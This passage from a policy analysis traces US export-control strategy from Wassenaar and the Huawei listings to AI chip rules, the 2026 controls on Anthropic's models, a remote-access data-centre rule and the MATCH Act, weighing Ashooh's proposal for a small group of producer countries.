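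BIS could therefore act first, as long as it then looked for partners. The procedure also avoided the delay of public notice and comment, which ECRA requires for emerging technology controls. Wolf and colleagues suspected that BIS chose it for this reason, though BIS did not explain its choice. BIS invited comments on the software rule only after the rule had taken effect.

#### Why BIS acted alone

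In the rule, BIS said only that national security required an immediate control. Two years later Thea Kendler, who by then held Ashooh's old post, gave the fullest explanation. She said that using AI on geospatial imagery raised security concerns and that BIS had found the United States to be "the sole developer of this type of software", according to WorldECR's *US Assistant Secretary for Export Administration pushes for plurilateralism* (2022).

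If she was right, the unilateral control fits Ashooh's reasoning well, because a buyer who was refused had no other supplier. But her claim depends on how broadly one reads the definition. Wolf and colleagues wondered whether matching an object's "rotational pattern" meant recognising it from different angles, which might be a common feature of image-recognition programs. They also suggested that commenters help BIS distinguish militarily useful software from ordinary commercial and open-source algorithms. On a broad reading, the United States was very unlikely to be the only developer of such software.

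#### What happened at Wassenaar

The government submitted its proposal to Wassenaar in 2020, but the members did not formally convene that year because of the pandemic. BIS extended the control in January 2021 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations*, 2021). A year later, it reported that the members' limited talks in 2021 had not left enough time for the proposal, and it extended the control again, to 6 January 2023, so that the government could keep pursuing it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022). Export Compliance Daily reported that month that BIS still planned to make the proposal, but the official notice is the better source here because BIS could not extend the control without having submitted one.

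The control on the software most likely lapsed, as there is no sign of a third extension. The table in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, last amended in January 2022, still gives 6 January 2023 as the end date. A copy of the BIS table checked in June 2026 has the same wording. The table still lists the software, but it also lists an epoxy with an end date in 2016, so being listed doesn't mean a control is still in force.

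The pandemic explains the first two years of delay, but the cause in 2022 is less clear. Russia invaded Ukraine that February and still had a veto. Because the talks are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether any member blocked the proposal. Members may have run out of time to agree on it.

This is also the only proposal from Ashooh's term for which BIS named the United States as the sponsor in its published rules. The proposal had to wait a year because the 2020 plenary did not take place. One failure in such unusual years isn't enough to judge Wassenaar by, but it shows a weakness in relying on a single annual meeting.

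### Huawei and other unilateral measures

BIS took its most consequential measures of these years outside Wassenaar. In May 2019, the Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. Suppliers then needed a licence to send them anything subject to US export rules, including ordinary parts that were not on any control list.

Wassenaar's lists apply to items, so a proposal there could cover a type of chip but could not single out Huawei. Ashooh's preference for joint controls therefore didn't settle what BIS should do about one company. Washington could ask allies to restrict Huawei too, but only outside Wassenaar's yearly list process.

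The listing also left a gap for the many chips that Huawei designed itself and had made in Taiwan. The factories could usually still deliver a chip without a US licence if it contained little enough controlled US content. BIS closed much of this gap in May 2020, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei-designed chips. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and said in July that it did not plan to supply the company after mid-September.

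A Wassenaar proposal submitted the same month would have waited until at least December for a decision. TSMC also depended on American equipment, so this case is an exception to the claim that unilateral controls send buyers elsewhere.

BIS also acted alone, and less visibly, by sending individual companies letters that required a licence for a particular sale. Borman said in December 2019 that BIS had been using these letters more often, including in a recent case involving a "very advanced" AI export to a country of concern. He did not name the company or the country.

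The department and the administration decided on the Huawei listing and the 2020 chip rule, and Ashooh's senior post at the time doesn't make them his personal choices. The Huawei measure that Freifeld linked to him by name was the milder rule on industry standards. Ashooh did sign the geospatial software rule himself.

BIS tightened the Huawei chip rule again in August 2020, a month after Ashooh left. The new version could cover chips Huawei bought from other designers as well as chips it designed itself.

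## AI chips and the turn to a smaller group of countries

In October 2022, two years after Ashooh left BIS, the United States restricted China's access to the chips used to train AI models and to the machines that make those chips. It did not go through Wassenaar. Four months later, Ashooh told a House committee that the existing regimes were "ill-suited for complex technology supply chains" and that a smaller group of countries should agree on controls of this kind.

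### Ashooh's proposal

In his statement of 7 February 2023, Ashooh called for an "agreed upon system" in which a few "stakeholder nations" would act together as the need arose. It would replace the "ad hoc approach" to semiconductors, which at the time meant a reported deal with the Netherlands and Japan that neither government had yet announced. A standing system would let governments agree on a procedure once and reuse it for other technologies.

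On 30 January 2024, Ashooh repeated the idea to a House subcommittee. He added that the members should be "the countries that control the development" of a technology, such as quantum computing, AI or semiconductors, and that the agreement should also cover the financing of such technology, which he had treated a year earlier as a gap in US law. This is his latest known statement of the proposal, so any comparison with later policy is an inference.

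Ashooh did not name the group's members, say whether one of them could block a control, or say whether they would review each other's sales. A group of five that decides by consensus can also deadlock, though far fewer members can veto a decision than in a body of 42.

Ashooh's aim changed less than his choice of forum. In 2018, he already spoke of partner nations denying technology to a common adversary, which describes a small group of allies better than Wassenaar. In 2024, he still thought controls work when the capable producers act together. But in his last year in office, BIS was counting on Wassenaar to adopt its geospatial software control, and by 2023 he wanted a separate body for the most advanced technology, citing the complexity of supply chains. He did not mention Russia in either statement.

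### Why Wassenaar lost support

Other critics saw Russia as the main problem. Speaking for BIS at Stanford in November 2023, Thea D. Rozman Kendler said Russia had "hampered the updating of controls on emerging technologies" at Wassenaar (*Remarks of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). Members had agreed on far less since Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls*, although the head of Wassenaar's secretariat still hoped in September 2023 for more agreement by the end of the year. Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch pointed out in CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* that Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and that any attempt to remove Russia would need the votes of all 42 members, including Russia's own.

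Critics also complain that Wassenaar is slow. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston noted in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, can bring a new one to market in much less time.

The third complaint, which matters most for AI chips, is that Wassenaar can't target China. Under its founding document, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", and expelling Russia would not change this. The problem predates 2022, because the same mandate applied throughout Ashooh's time in office.

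### A new regime or matching national rules

In May 2022, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed a fifth export control regime for technologically advanced democracies. It would take up controls that Russia was blocking elsewhere and deal with problems outside the old regimes' mandates, such as China's use of civilian technology for its military, its pursuit of dominance in key industries, and the use of commercial products to abuse human rights. Its remit was much broader than Ashooh's "targeted technology areas".

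Members would have to pass laws letting them control unlisted items and target particular countries. Wolf and Weinstein said most allies could so far do this only against Russia and Belarus. In return, most US extraterritorial rules would stop applying to exports from member countries. The two wanted governments to start at once because they expected the informal cooperation against Russia to fade unless each country wrote it into law. They also admitted that members would find it hard to tell a security measure from trade protection.

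Governments took a less formal route in 2024, as France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, Norway and others imposed their own national controls on technologies that Wassenaar had not listed, mostly quantum computers and chipmaking items. On 6 September 2024, BIS added similar US controls, along with an exception that lets companies export the items without a licence to countries with equivalent rules. By then, eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) had adopted or announced such rules. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for every one.

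Any country can join this arrangement without permission, and Russia can't block it. A government that copies the controls gets easier access to American technology, a reward much like the one Wolf and Weinstein had in mind. But the arrangement has no charter, and each country decides for itself which sales to refuse, as at Wassenaar.

Goods move freely within the European Union, so a company can send an item from a member country that controls it to one that doesn't, and export it from there. The European Commission proposed letting EU countries adopt controls that Russia had vetoed at Wassenaar, which would make their lists more uniform.

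Of the two remedies, the matching controls are closer in scope to Ashooh's, because they cover particular technologies and work alongside Wassenaar. But they are also fairly close to the ad hoc approach he wanted to replace.

### The case for keeping Wassenaar

Neither Ashooh nor Wolf and Weinstein wanted to abolish Wassenaar. Many countries base their export control laws on the regimes' lists, and Kendler said that without the regimes, many US allies would not have the powers they have today. Closing Wassenaar could therefore weaken controls on ordinary military and dual-use goods while governments rewrote their laws.

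Wassenaar also reaches countries that a small group would leave out. India and Turkey are members, and Taiwan, Singapore and Israel follow similar lists without being members. An agreement among producers can work for a machine that three countries make, but it is much less useful for a technology that dozens of countries can make or resell. Junusova and Reinsch, of CSIS, warned that nearly 150 countries have weak oversight of such trade.

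European governments also worry that China would treat a new regime as an alliance against it and retaliate against their trade. Wassenaar's neutral mandate makes it a poor forum for restricting China, but it also makes membership less risky for countries that don't want to take sides.

### Chips and chipmaking tools, 2022 to 2024

The United States imposed export controls alone in October 2022. They applied to the whole of China and required Americans to get a licence before helping its most advanced chip factories. An American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

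The first big gap came from where the United States set its limits. Nvidia started selling China slightly weaker chips that fell below them, and BIS later found these chips nearly as good for training AI models. Allies that copied the American limits would have left the same gap, so joint action does not fix a badly chosen threshold.

Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 with controls on chipmaking equipment. Both announced their plans in March. Japan began enforcing its controls in July and the Netherlands in September, and Chinese factories stocked up in the meantime. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

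Both governments relied on laws they already had, in Japan's case one from 1949. Allen and Goldston, of CSIS, concluded that a lack of legal powers could not fully explain why allies had been slow, and that weak US diplomacy or a lack of political will might be to blame. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) attributed some of the reluctance to officials and business leaders in Tokyo who feared provoking Beijing and hurting companies that depend on Chinese customers. He argued that Washington needs to offset such costs, which Ashooh did not discuss in his statements.

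The allies' rules were also weaker. Japan did not presume that it would refuse licences, whereas the United States generally did for chips, and neither ally restricted sales to Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, still counted the deal as a political success because three countries had agreed, outside any regime, on peacetime controls to deal with China. The deal is the best evidence that a group like Ashooh's is possible, though it took months of talks and the three countries' rules only partly matched.

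In October 2023, BIS tightened its controls on chips and equipment, again without waiting for its partners. Kendler defended the decision in her Stanford speech the next month, saying "we could not wait" because of the security risk. But she acknowledged that the controls were "not multilateral", and she compared controls that other producers don't share to "damming half the river".

The two positions are easier to reconcile for chips than for chipmaking equipment. Kendler argued that the foreign direct product rule gave the United States "unique control" over advanced chips, even those made in Taiwan, as the Huawei case had already suggested. The United States still needed Japan and the Netherlands to control equipment. Kendler also warned that American dominance in a technology may not last.

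On 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to nearly all foreign-made chipmaking equipment. BIS again acted alone, but it exempted Japanese and Dutch toolmakers, among others. South Korea was not exempt, though it could qualify later by adopting equivalent controls. The exemption was a concession to allies, since Japanese and Dutch rules still didn't match U.S. rules.

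### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier access for trusted allies. It also created the first US control on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The US wrote the rule and chose the trusted countries alone, so even those allies had no say in running the system.

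The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25 percent tariff on them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticised these reversals for leaving the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unsure what to plan for.

Ashooh had worried that foreign companies would undercut American controls, but in 2025 the United States loosened its own controls after pressing allies to accept the cost of restricting sales to China. A standing agreement might have required it to consult its partners first, but Ashooh did not say whether his group would require this of its members.

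### The controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to finished AI models. It ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

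The dispute was about jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon had raised the problem, and the administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an interest in minimising the problem, but the government had given it no detailed written evidence.

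On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on how to release future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

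The US acted alone, and could cut off access without partners because Anthropic was the only supplier. The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. If European governments build or buy alternatives, the US will lose customers among its allies in the way Ashooh described for chip equipment in China.

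### Remote access and the five countries

By November 2026, BIS was trying to stop Chinese companies from renting access to chips they weren't allowed to buy. Since 2009, it had held that letting a foreign customer use a computer over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company could train a model on restricted chips in another country's data centre. The law firm Wiley explained the change in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

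An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of chip power, totalled across all the chips involved. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule does not cover the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. BIS also used the rule to formally remove the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

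The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) unilaterally adopted both the rule and the separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the US export control system. These threats might make other governments police their data centres, but they are very different from the agreed system Ashooh proposed.

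The rule also shows a limit of Ashooh's proposal. An agreement among "the countries that control the development" of AI chips would probably leave out most of the places through which chips reach China. Those places matter because they have data centres and resellers, whether or not they make chips. In April 2024, Japan's trade ministry suggested working on export controls with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which belongs to Wassenaar. A producers' group would need a similar arrangement with countries outside it.

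### The MATCH Act

Congress has tried to force allies to align their export controls with those of the US, which diplomacy only partly achieved. On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to advance a bill with this aim, the MATCH Act (short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), along with other export control bills (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that endorsed the bill, says that as introduced it gave allied countries that make chipmaking tools 150 days to match US restrictions on China (*H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026)).

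The sponsor's revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allows 240 days. US officials would have 90 days to identify the most important machines and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. When choosing the machines, they would have to consider whether China or another country of concern already makes comparable ones in large numbers. They would also have to start talks with the allies immediately.

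If an ally had not matched the controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend US rules to that country's toolmakers, with one possible delay of up to 60 days. It could lift those rules once the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its controls. The law would expire after five years.

The committee also backed a gentler bill that day, voting 44 to 0 according to LegiList's *STRIDE Act*. The STRIDE Act would direct the Secretary of State to seek common controls with allies across the semiconductor supply chain, including design tools and technical help, and to report to Congress every quarter (FDD Action (2026)). It is closer to Ashooh's proposal because it relies on agreement, but it would not itself create a standing group.

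The MATCH Act is meant to achieve what Ashooh wanted, similar restrictions on every major supplier, but it would do so by threatening the partners he hoped to bring into a group. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" in early December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash* (2026). The Chinese state owns that outlet and has an interest in publicising a quarrel among allies. But a report on a Taiwanese news site, 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026), also describes Dutch and EU opposition. The EU's trade commissioner said that allies should settle export controls through discussion, without one side imposing them.

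China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. In early December 2026, supporters were trying to add the bill to the annual defence bill and pass it before the end of the year. A senior European official said the White House had told the EU that the bill was Congress's own initiative.
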